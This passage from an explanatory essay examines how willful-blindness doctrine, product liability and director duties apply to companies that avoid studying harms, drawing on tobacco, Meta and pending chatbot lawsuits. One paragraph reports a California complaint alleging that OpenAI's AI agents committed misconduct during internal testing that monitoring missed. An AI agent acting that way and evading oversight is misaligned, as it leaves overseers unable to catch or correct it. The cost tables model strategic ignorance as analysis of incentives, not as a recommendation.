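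Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the same court, dissented with three colleagues, objecting that the jury could convict Jewell without finding that he was aware of a high probability of drugs in the car. He gave the example of a child who carries home a gift-wrapped package from Mexico and decides not to look inside, but is innocent. Kennedy also thought the trial judge should have told the jury to acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs, and should not have presented ignorance as an alternative to knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires awareness of a high probability and protects anyone who sincerely believed otherwise or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

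Courts usually don't treat a failure to ask questions as deliberate avoidance of the truth. In *United States v. Giovanetti*, Posner (1990) considered the case of Janis, a landlord whose tenants took illegal bets in the house he rented to them. The house was just off Janis's route to work, and prosecutors pointed out that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner replied that Janis had shown a lack of curiosity but had done nothing to keep the truth from reaching him. If the house had been on his usual route and he had changed the route for fear of what he would see, that would have been deliberate avoidance. Posner accepted that avoidance can be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will", but found no evidence of that either.

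The U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a company in a civil case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a version made for a foreign market, which had no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and cleared the fryer, and Pentalpha sold it to companies that resold it in the United States. The Court could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability".

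The Court held that to be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. A lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose, but upheld the verdict because Pentalpha's conduct met the stricter one.

The Court also distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The table applies the Court's definitions to a developer whose chatbot makes suicidal users worse.

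| State of mind | What it would mean for the developer |
|---|---|
| Negligence | It didn't know of a serious risk that it should have known about |
| Recklessness | It knew of the serious risk and launched the chatbot anyway |
| Willful blindness | It believed that the chatbot very probably did this, and took steps to avoid confirming it |
| Knowledge | It had test results showing that the chatbot did this |

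Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter. He still thought willful blindness was not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. But he added that juries can often infer actual knowledge from someone's attempts to avoid confirming what they already believe. A plaintiff might therefore use a cancelled test as evidence that executives already knew the answer, without relying on willful blindness.

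According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Supreme Court had never before accepted willful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge. The Court was interpreting a federal patent statute, so state courts don't have to use the same test in injury lawsuits.

### Three invented developers

Suppose a developer launches a chatbot without considering whether long conversations could deepen a user's delusions. The developer is not willfully blind, because it doesn't believe the harm is probable and hasn't tried to avoid learning about it. It may still be negligent, especially if other developers were testing for the harm. After several news reports and many complaints, a jury may find it hard to believe that nobody at the company had thought of it.

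Suppose a developer plans to test how its chatbot responds to suicidal users. A small pilot produces some alarming replies, a lawyer warns that plaintiffs could obtain the full results, and the managers cancel the test. Cancelling it is a deliberate act, so the case depends on what the managers believed. If the pilot had convinced them that the chatbot very probably made such users worse, the developer meets both requirements. If they thought there was a 30% chance, it probably doesn't, although its ignorance is just as strategic. Courts have not attached a percentage to "high probability", but it is hard to describe 30% as high.

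The plaintiffs would also have to prove the company's motive for cancelling the test. The lawyer's advice is normally confidential, but the company cannot withhold evidence of the pilot, the budget or the cancelled plan from the court just because a lawyer discussed them. If the managers say they cancelled the test to avoid delaying the launch, the jury must decide whether to believe them.

Another developer runs many tests but chooses those it expects to pass. It measures replies to single messages and leaves out conversations that last for weeks, where its support staff have reported problems. This resembles what Pentalpha did when it commissioned a patent search and withheld the fact that would have made the search useful, though it looks more diligent than cancelling a test. A jury could find willful blindness if the managers excluded long conversations because they believed these were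 probably harmful, but it should not if they used short tests because these were cheap and everyone else used them.

Much depends on how "the fact" is defined. A developer whose chatbot has had a billion conversations can be almost certain that it has given someone dangerous advice, yet may sincerely doubt that this happens in as many as one in 1,000. A plaintiff will want to define the fact as the existence of dangerous replies, while the developer will prefer to define it as a high rate of them or as the danger to the particular user who died.

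The doctrine therefore covers only some strategic ignorance. A developer runs the greatest risk when it suspects what it will find, starts to look and then stops. It runs less risk if it never assigns anyone to look, because Posner's distinction between avoidance and a lack of curiosity protects companies that are ignorant by default. A cautious lawyer might conclude that never planning a test that could produce unwelcome results is safer than cancelling one.

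Companies can also divide what they know among their staff. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who presented several smaller cheques at once. A federal appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to prove fraud, which usually requires at least one person to have had a dishonest state of mind. A developer cannot count on protecting itself by separating support staff who know about complaints from researchers who know how to measure them.

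### Knowing a rate without knowing the cases

Some legal claims require knowledge of a particular wrong, so a company can know that its failure rate is high and still win. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller sued eBay over counterfeits that users sold on its site. Tiffany's test purchases suggested that about three-quarters of the supposed Tiffany silver there was fake. The trial judge criticised the method but accepted that the problem was substantial, and eBay knew about it. A federal appeals court still ruled that eBay was not liable for contributing to trademark infringement, because liability required knowledge of particular fake listings, and eBay removed those that Tiffany reported. The court warned that a company with reason to suspect counterfeits may not deliberately avoid learning which listings are fake, but found that eBay hadn't done this.

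In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the same court considered an estimate by YouTube's employees that 75–80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates did not by themselves show that YouTube knew about particular infringing videos. It said willful blindness could establish this knowledge and sent the case back to the trial judge. In 2013 the judge ruled for YouTube, even though the company had in effect measured its own failure rate.

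*Walters v. OpenAI* is the closest AI equivalent. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The judge found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the statement as fact, because ChatGPT had warned of its limits and the journalist soon established that the claim was false. The judge also found that Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, or that anyone there knew or suspected the statement was false. OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not count as such knowledge.

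This supports the prediction by Henderson and colleagues that general knowledge of hallucination would carry little legal risk. It also means that a developer takes on little defamation risk by measuring its overall hallucination rate. OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination even helped it answer the charge of carelessness. But a single trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and the outcome might have been different if Walters had reported the falsehood and ChatGPT had kept repeating it.

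The distinction between knowing a failure rate and knowing which cases will fail matters less when a product injures people. A court can hold a carmaker responsible if it knew that its brakes fail in one car in 1,000, even if it didn't know which car would crash. A developer that has measured how often its chatbot encourages suicide would likewise find it hard to defend itself by saying it didn't know which user was in danger.

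### Negligence and product liability

Constructive knowledge can be a demanding standard. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker who had fallen ill after decades of exposure to asbestos sued the manufacturers. A federal appeals court held them to the knowledge of an expert in their field, and said that a manufacturer has a duty to test its product and to do as much research as the danger requires. The court counted it against the manufacturers that none of them had tested what their products did to insulation workers.

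Ignorance is also only a partial defence to a failure-to-warn claim under strict product liability. In California, manufacturers must warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer is therefore in a weak position if it skipped a standard test for a well-known harm, but has a real defence if nobody knew how to measure the harm. The outcome is less clear when a risk would show up only in the developer's own unexamined conversation logs. The developer could argue that the risk was not knowable from the available science, and a court that agreed would reward it for not looking.

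Ignorance can put a company at a disadvantage in design-defect cases. Under one of California's tests, once a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that has never measured the risks of a sycophantic chatbot has little evidence to make that case.

Still, US courts often refuse to treat a failure to test as a wrong in itself. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court rejected an independent duty to do long-term testing because nobody could know what the missing tests would have found. The plaintiff had to show a defective design or an inadequate warning. This is the causation problem that Weil raised. It can make ignorance useful to a developer, because a plaintiff may lose for lack of test results even if the court accepts that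 the developer should have tested.

The plaintiff in a negligence case must also show that the harm was foreseeable, and whether it was depends on how broadly the court describes it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) considers AI agents that operate with little or no human oversight. Such an agent might control a home's appliances, turn on the stove while the resident is asleep and start a fire. The resident will say that anyone could foresee an agent in charge of a stove injuring someone, while the developer will say that nobody could have foreseen this particular chain of events. If the court accepts the developer's description, the claim fails.

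Abungu thinks courts should not accept a developer's surprise at its system's behavior as a defense against liability, because developers chose to make their systems hard to understand and predict, often in exchange for better performance. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that was surprised because it hadn't run a test.

Abungu proposes changing the law only where it doesn't already favour victims. There, a judge deciding whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care would need to find only that agents can foreseeably cause physical injury by malfunctioning, pursuing the wrong goal or being misused. Courts would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote from its conduct. The developer could no longer end the case early by saying it had never seen the failure before. But the victim would still need evidence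 of what a careful developer would have done, so the lack of test results would still matter.

The proposal covers only personal injury by autonomous agents, and judges have not adopted it. Other scholars Abungu discusses also want courts to consider the general type of harm, although some doubt that judges will agree about what was foreseeable. Two courts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same accident. A developer deciding whether to run a test has to treat *U*, the liability of a company that didn't know, as uncertain.

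### Punitive damages

A company's knowledge of a danger matters most when a plaintiff asks for punitive damages. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for compensation. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, which is hard to prove against a developer that was unaware of the danger.

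California law gives executives another reason to stay ignorant of what their staff know. A company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, approved it, or knowingly employed someone dangerous. If a junior researcher finds that a chatbot harms people in crisis, the plaintiffs will try to show that the finding reached someone senior. A company could reduce its risk of punitive damages by keeping such findings from its executives, but the practice would look terrible to a jury that learned of it.

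Ignorance does not always prevent punitive damages either. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products* (1985), a California appeals court upheld them for a woman who had developed toxic shock syndrome from a tampon. The evidence included the company's inadequate testing despite customer complaints. A jury can therefore find conscious disregard in a decision not to investigate, if the company had enough warning that something was wrong.

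Suppose that in the earlier cost model, a developer that knew about the flaw would pay $60 million in compensation and $40 million in punitive damages. A developer that doesn't test avoids the punitive damages, and pays compensation only if the plaintiffs prove that a careful developer would have found the flaw. The developer in that model tests only if *U* is above about $43.3 million, so the plaintiffs' chance of success would have to exceed 72%. A 25% chance of punitive damages for deliberately not looking would raise *U* by $10 million and lower the required chance to about 56%. The threat of punishment for ignorance therefore partly offsets the difficulty of proving negligence, but a developer that expects to win most cases will still prefer not to test.

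### What directors have to find out

Shareholders can sue directors who make no effort to learn about serious problems. The rule comes from Delaware, whose law governs the boards of many large US companies, including OpenAI's main operating business. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for informing them whether the company is obeying the law. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to show that directors utterly failed to set up such a system or consciously ignored its reports.

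*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty look more demanding. Three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and that managers had received worrying reports that never reached the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its factories. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream, and the board had to make its own effort to monitor it.

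By analogy, a company whose main product is a chatbot should have a way for its directors to hear about serious harm to users. But Delaware judges have applied the duty mainly to breaches of the law and been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risks. The duty also requires a reporting system, not any particular evaluation, so a board could receive a safety report every quarter and never see the failure rate for users in crisis.

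The rule gives directors mixed incentives. They can be sued for having no system, but a working system will eventually reveal problems, and they can then be sued for ignoring those. Unlike the company's other liabilities, this one threatens the directors personally, so it may influence the executives and directors who decide whether to look for problems, even if the company could easily afford to pay its victims.

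### What plaintiffs claim OpenAI knew

People who sue AI developers usually make several claims that require different degrees of knowledge. Edelson PC's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for example, accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and failure to warn, the last under both negligence and strict liability. Even if the plaintiff cannot prove what OpenAI knew, some of these claims can survive on what it should have known. Abungu notes that courts seem increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products, which they must do before strict product liability can apply.

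In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that the company compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch ahead of Google. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that the chatbot urged the teenager more than 100 times to seek help, and it blames misuse, including "unforeseeable use". That phrase refers to what he did with the chatbot, so it is narrower than a claim that nobody could have foreseen how the model would behave.

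If the allegation is true, the shortened test is good evidence of negligence, and perhaps of recklessness if staff warned that a week was not enough. It is weaker evidence of willful blindness, because a company hurrying to beat a competitor may have no wish to avoid the results. The plaintiffs would need more evidence, such as a message from a manager who expected a longer test to reveal a problem and wanted to launch before it did.

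The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the company's software had detected the danger even if no employee had read the conversations. Courts haven't settled whether an automatic flag that nobody reads counts as a company's knowledge. If it does, developers might have a reason not to install detectors, since every flag would add to what they legally know. Otherwise, a developer could run detectors for years and keep its staff ignorant by not assigning anyone to read the results. The question matters less in a negligence case, since a careful company would presumably check some of the flagged messages.

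*Raine* is one of 12 cases that a California judge agreed to coordinate in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the coordinated cases by early December 2026, so it is still unknown how a judge or jury will treat gaps in OpenAI's testing.

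A federal judge touched on this question in a procedural ruling, refusing OpenAI's request to halt a lawsuit over a death while state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, one reason was that failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between suicide and violence against others. A developer that has studied only self-harm might therefore have a better defence when its chatbot contributes to a killing. That gives it some reason to be careful about which harms it studies, although plaintiffs can still argue that it should have known about the others.

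On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

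To prove that OpenAI hid known risks, the states will need evidence of what the company knew, but they may not need it to prove that OpenAI misled people about safety. Consumer protection laws vary, but many prohibit misleading claims whether or not the company knew they were false, and US regulators have long expected advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. Under such rules, a developer that calls its chatbot safe without having measured the danger cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. It could avoid the problem by making no claims about safety, but it would lose whatever customers those claims would have attracted.

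California's attorney general sued separately in November. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch misconduct by the company's AI agents during internal testing, although OpenAI had assured the public that it watched such tests constantly. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the misconduct only when an outside company told it.

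The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs of the problem. Which of the two happened could decide a claim that required knowledge, because staff can only ignore a sign they have seen, but may miss one through carelessness. California is suing partly under its unfair competition law, however, which generally does not require proof that a company knew its statements were misleading, so a promise of constant oversight can count as misleading even if the people who made it believed it.

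## How Meta and the tobacco companies handled research into harm

Lawsuits have made public many internal records from cigarette makers and from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, including messages in which managers discuss whether to study the harm their products might do. In both cases, there is more evidence that companies hid what they had found than that they refused to look. That may be partly because a study that nobody proposed leaves no documents behind.

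### The cigarette makers' agreement

According to US government lawyers, the largest American cigarette makers and British American Tobacco agreed informally not to do biological tests on cigarettes in their own laboratories or to compete over whose cigarettes were least harmful. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement*, which collects documents about the arrangement, reports the lawyers' view that the companies did this partly to avoid public questions about the diseases smoking causes. The lawyers were working on *United States v. Philip Morris*, a racketeering case the government brought in 1999.

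Such an agreement makes it safer for a company to stay silent, because smokers have no reason to distrust one brand for not publishing test results if the other brands don't either.

William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, testified in 2002 that colleagues and superiors had told him about the agreement. He understood it to mean that no company would do internal biological research on its cigarettes as sold. A 1968 memo by Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, also mentions "previous arrangements within the tobacco industry".

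But Wakeham wrote the memo to argue for doing the research. He thought Philip Morris needed its own data to answer public health studies, and believed some competitors had already expanded their biological work. American Tobacco, he wrote, had moved its research from a medical college to its own facility in extreme secrecy. British American Tobacco left the agreement in 1976 to better market low-tar cigarettes. In 1981, Frank Colby of R.J. Reynolds reported that Philip Morris had kept animal laboratories in the United States for at least three or four years, despite the "alleged" agreement. Even with an informal agreement in place, the companies evidently had commercial reasons to know more than their competitors did.

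In 1980 Robert Seligman, Philip Morris's vice president for research and development, circulated a list of subjects he felt the company should avoid. They included developing new tests for whether a substance causes cancer and trying to relate human disease to smoking. The positive effects of smoking were on the list of suitable subjects. A company that doesn't develop new cancer tests also helps keep the harm hard to measure.

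### What the cigarette makers knew and hid

The cigarette makers also did extensive research. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* traces the industry's animal studies back to at least the 1960s, when companies were trying to make a safe cigarette by removing the chemicals that caused cancer. From the late 1970s, Philip Morris tested possible additives by having mice inhale smoke and by painting substances on their skin. It refined its methods at laboratories in Germany and Belgium. Colby described the agreement as a ban on animal laboratories in the companies' US premises, so the European work would not have broken it.

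In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public. Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) reproduces the introduction to her opinion, in which she wrote that the companies had known many of the facts about smoking for at least 50 years and had denied them throughout. She also harshly criticized the companies' lawyers, who "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake".

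Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes Judge Gladys Kessler's finding that the tobacco companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and regulation. This finding covers non-disclosure and, where managers ended studies because they feared the results, strategic ignorance. She also found that the companies destroyed documents and wrongly claimed attorney-client privilege for many thousands of others.

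Kessler rejected part of the government's case, finding that it had failed to prove that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court later upheld her decision only in part. Among other remedies, she ordered the companies to keep publishing their internal litigation documents for 15 years, as Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* reports. In a later settlement announced by the Justice Department, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds agreed to pay $6.25 million to support an online collection of such documents. Corporate lawyers can also find decades of examples there of research that ended up in court.

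The cigarette makers could not keep secret that smoking kills, because outsiders could compare the deaths of smokers and non-smokers without the companies' help. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Researchers studying how a social network or chatbot affects its users often need data that only the company holds, so the company's ignorance can last longer.

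### Meta after the 2021 leak

Vanian (2026) writes in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago to analyse how its services affected people, partly to show that it took the risks seriously.

On September 14, 2021, the Wall Street Journal published some of the results, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one study, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they already disliked how their bodies looked. The study relied on the girls' own accounts and had no comparison group, so it could not establish how much harm the app caused. The figure still damaged Meta far more than having no figure would have.

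The next day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told senior executives in an email that recent events had made him consider whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico, and The Verge described it in *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, reposted by Digitpatrox. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked surprisingly well for it. He thought YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand", while Twitter and Snap perhaps lacked the money for such research.

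Zuckerberg also complained that Meta attracted more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms. He had a point about how people read such numbers. Suppose two platforms each carry 1,000 abusive images. If one detects and reports 900 of them and the other only 100, a reader comparing the reports will think the more careful platform is nine times worse.

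Apple is also a poor comparison because it has less to study and is less able to study it. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* notes that Apple does not run a social network, and that its iMessage service is encrypted so that only the people in a conversation can read it.

The email is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of blame can make a chief executive reconsider research, though it does not order the research to stop. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta deserved praise for studying these problems, and the drawbacks he described were leaks and hostile press coverage rather than lawsuits. But he labeled the email "privileged and confidential", a phrase companies use when they hope to keep a document out of court.

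Two vice presidents replied in favour of continuing the research. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. That limit would be hard to apply to a new harm, because finding the correlation takes research. David Ginsberg thought that internal research helped Meta make a good product, whatever it did for society.

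A few days later Guy Rosen, who led work on the platforms' safety, set out a range of options. A milder option was to centralise the teams that studied sensitive topics and control who saw their work. The most extreme was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when the company needed research. The executives recommended centralising. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was about to testify to Congress and warned that announcing the change afterwards would make it look as if he had been hiding something, so Meta announced it before he testified.

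Meta therefore kept its ability to research harm, but made it harder for its own staff to see the findings. Its spokesman Andy Stone told The Verge that the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to introduce accounts with built-in protections for teenagers.

### The dispute over children in virtual reality

Former employees allege that Meta later went further. Two of its former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at a Senate hearing on September 9, 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2025). Sattizahn worked at Meta until 2024, partly on the safety of its virtual reality products.

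According to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*, Sattizahn said that his team had learned of children in Germany facing demands for sex acts and nude photos in virtual reality, and that Meta told the researchers to erase the evidence. He also said that after he found psychological harm to women, Meta demanded that he change his future research to avoid gathering such data. This second allegation, if true, is a plain case of strategic ignorance, while the first is about destroying knowledge the company already had.

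A week later, ten senators from both parties wrote to Zuckerberg about these and other whistleblowers' claims. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025), describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. According to the whistleblowers, company lawyers altered or blocked studies of teenagers' safety. Researchers were also told not to ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image.

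Meta's lawyers allegedly cited "regulatory concerns" and a wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the product. Under US privacy law, a service aimed at the general public must get parents' consent before collecting data from a child under 13, but only if it actually knows that the user is that young. A survey that identified such children could therefore create this duty, while a strong suspicion would not. Savage also alleged a commercial motive, because removing the children would reduce the number of active users that Meta reported to shareholders. She said that Meta had shut down a study she proposed to improve Facebook's data on users' ages.

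Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and that, since the start of 2022, it had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, on issues including youth safety and well-being.

Both accounts could be true. A company can approve 180 studies and still reject the few most likely to produce an alarming number, or approve them only after removing the most revealing questions. The total counts a study of headset comfort the same as a study of how often adults solicit children. Meta's rejected proposals and its lawyers' reasons would be better evidence, and the senators asked for both. The senators called the alleged conduct willful blindness, though a court would first need evidence of what Meta's managers believed.

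Some of the gap may exist because these harms are hard to measure. When a senator asked what proportion of young users encountered sexual content or abuse, Savage said that explicit content is hard to monitor in virtual reality. She could only estimate that any child in a social space there would see something very inappropriate. But according to the letter, some researchers who lacked permission for a proper study read reviews in Meta's own app store as a rough substitute. The reviews pointed them to Meta's Horizon platform, which had the most complaints about underage users, sexual violence, gambling and paedophilia.

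### What the juries decided

In March 2026, juries found against Meta on two consecutive days. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties for endangering children. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jurors voted 10–2 that the companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

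Internal research was important evidence in both trials. New Mexico accused Meta of breaking consumer protection law by failing to disclose what it knew about addiction and child sexual exploitation. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports that jurors watched a recorded interview in which the state's lawyers confronted Zuckerberg with internal messages and users' emails going back to 2008. Meta's lawyers replied that the company disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful material, though some got through. In Los Angeles, jurors received a steady supply of company documents, according to *In US social media trial, Meta’s internal records complicate its youth narrative* (Dinzeo, 2026).

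Haugen saw the verdicts as confirmation that Meta had compared designs and repeatedly chosen profit over safety, according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026). If so, the research harmed Meta in court because its managers had not acted on it. Meta disagrees and says that teenagers' mental health is complex and cannot be linked to a single app.

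The Los Angeles verdict casts some doubt on the theory in Zuckerberg's email that YouTube avoided attention by not looking for harm, because YouTube lost alongside Meta. The verdict doesn't settle whether ignorance protects a company, since the jury found that YouTube did know of the danger, and Zuckerberg may have been wrong about how little it studied. But a company that looks ignorant to a competitor can still have enough evidence in its files to lose a lawsuit.

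Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal, and the law professor Eric Goldman told the Inquirer that judges might reduce the awards or overturn the verdicts. The awards were small for companies of this size. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $375 million every 16 hours. The thousands of other cases are a greater threat. If 2,000 more plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion. At the time of the verdicts, New Mexico was due back in court in May to seek changes to Meta's platforms, and a Kentucky school district's case was next in federal court.

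In June 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reported on newly released records of Zuckerberg asking whether to stop studying harm to users' mental health. In August, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its research on users. He said the leak had taught him how easily people could misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. A company that followed his advice would withhold its research but still know its failure rates, and a court could still order it to hand them over.

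### What Meta and TikTok told European regulators

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to assess their risks and publish reports. During the trials, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a Georgetown University research centre, compared Meta's and TikTok's reports with internal documents from the US lawsuits. It found that the companies' public claims about safety consistently differed from the data they collected on risks and on how well their protections worked.

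The institute's announcement, *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design*, gives several examples. Often fewer than 2% of young users turned on tools such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use the optional reminders. In 2023, Meta found that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months, and that 22% of these recommendations led to a request to follow an account. Even one recommendation per minor would mean more than 400,000 requests.

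Meta knew about the danger in this case, because it had measured how many children it exposed, how often this led to an attempt at contact, and whether its remedies were likely to work. But comparing a public report with internal data cannot show how much else Meta chose not to measure, because researchers can only use data that exist.

### Which lesson companies are likely to draw

Vanian's March 29, 2026 CNBC article on the verdicts warns that researchers' work can become a liability. *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, a summary of the article in The National CIO Review, adds that companies may become less willing to study harm to users if they treat the studies as legal risks. Meta's research contradicted its public statements. A company could avoid that conflict by doing less research, but it could also stop calling its product safe, publish what it knows, or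 fix the problem.

Suppose a company suspects that its product harms some users. The table gives invented costs for five responses, leaving out the small cost of the research itself.

| Response (costs in $ million) | Expected liability | Lost sales or cost of a fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the harm, hide the results and call the product safe | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Don't study it, and call the product safe | 50 | 0 | 50 |
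| Don't study it, and make no claims about safety | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Study it and publish a warning | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Study it and fix the product | 10 | 55 | 65 |

The company does best by not studying the harm and calling the product safe. A verdict that doubles the liability for hiding research, from $100 million to $200 million, doesn't affect a company that wouldn't do the research anyway. If courts also raise the liability for unsupported safety claims from $50 million to $80 million, the company will stop making the claims, but it still won't study the harm. It will fix the product only if staying silent and ignorant also becomes more expensive. Raising the liability for that from $30 million to $50 million would be enough, because silence would then cost $80 million in total and a fix $65 million.

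The two juries punished the companies for more than hiding research. The Los Angeles jury held the companies responsible for failing to warn, so silence would not have been a complete defence. But both verdicts relied heavily on what the companies knew, and neither establishes what a company would owe if it had never done the research. A cautious lawyer could therefore read them as a reason to publish research into harm or as a reason not to do it.

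The cigarette makers avoided some questions, studied others in private and kept denying that smoking was dangerous. After the leak, Meta kept doing research but restricted access to it, and its former employees say that it also narrowed the questions they could ask. It still makes claims about safety. It has changed some of its products, but the low use of optional tools suggests that many of these changes did little. The built-in protections in its teen accounts may work better. The companies usually responded by controlling their research more tightly, and to some extent they deliberately avoided learning about the most dangerous subjects.

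Most of this behaviour came before the verdicts, so it cannot show what anyone learned from them. For AI developers, the warnings are still predictions. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* quotes Kate Blocker, who sees "a significant gap in research" on how chatbots affect children's development, but that gap existed before the verdicts. Meta is also an AI developer, and the senators' letter mentions a survey Meta had conducted by December 2023 on parents' worries about children using generative AI, in which the parents wanted more controls. The senators asked Meta for all its research on how often its AI tools harmed children, which a survey of parents' worries could not measure.

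## What AI developers measure, publish and leave unmeasured

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with almost every major model, so outsiders can see which failures the companies test for and which figures they later stop reporting. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which runs the most popular chatbot and faces many of the lawsuits.

### Hallucination

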